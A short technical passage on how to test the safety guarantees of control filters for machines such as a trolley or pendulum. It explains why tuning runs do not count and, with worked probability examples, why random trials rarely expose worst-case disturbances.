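The rule requires independent runs under the conditions in which the machine will later work. Steps within a run do not count separately, because a system that is safe at one step will usually be safe at the next. Repeated runs with one trained filter also provide little evidence about how a retrained filter would behave. Testing that requires multiple training runs, and even five training runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

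Runs that the designer used for tuning do not count either. For example, Wabersich and Zeilinger used simulations to set the allowed error for their 2018 pendulum test.

A hard guarantee covers the worst disturbance, which random tests rarely produce. Suppose the trolley's filter is designed for gusts of up to 9.9 cm, but the real gusts are spread evenly up to 10 cm in both directions. The guarantee is false, but a violation requires a gust of more than 9.9 cm towards the end of the track just when the plan is at its limit. The probability of such a gust is 0.5%. If the plan reaches its limit once per run, 300 runs have a 22% chance of all staying safe. A single violation, however, proves that at least one condition of the hard guarantee did not hold.
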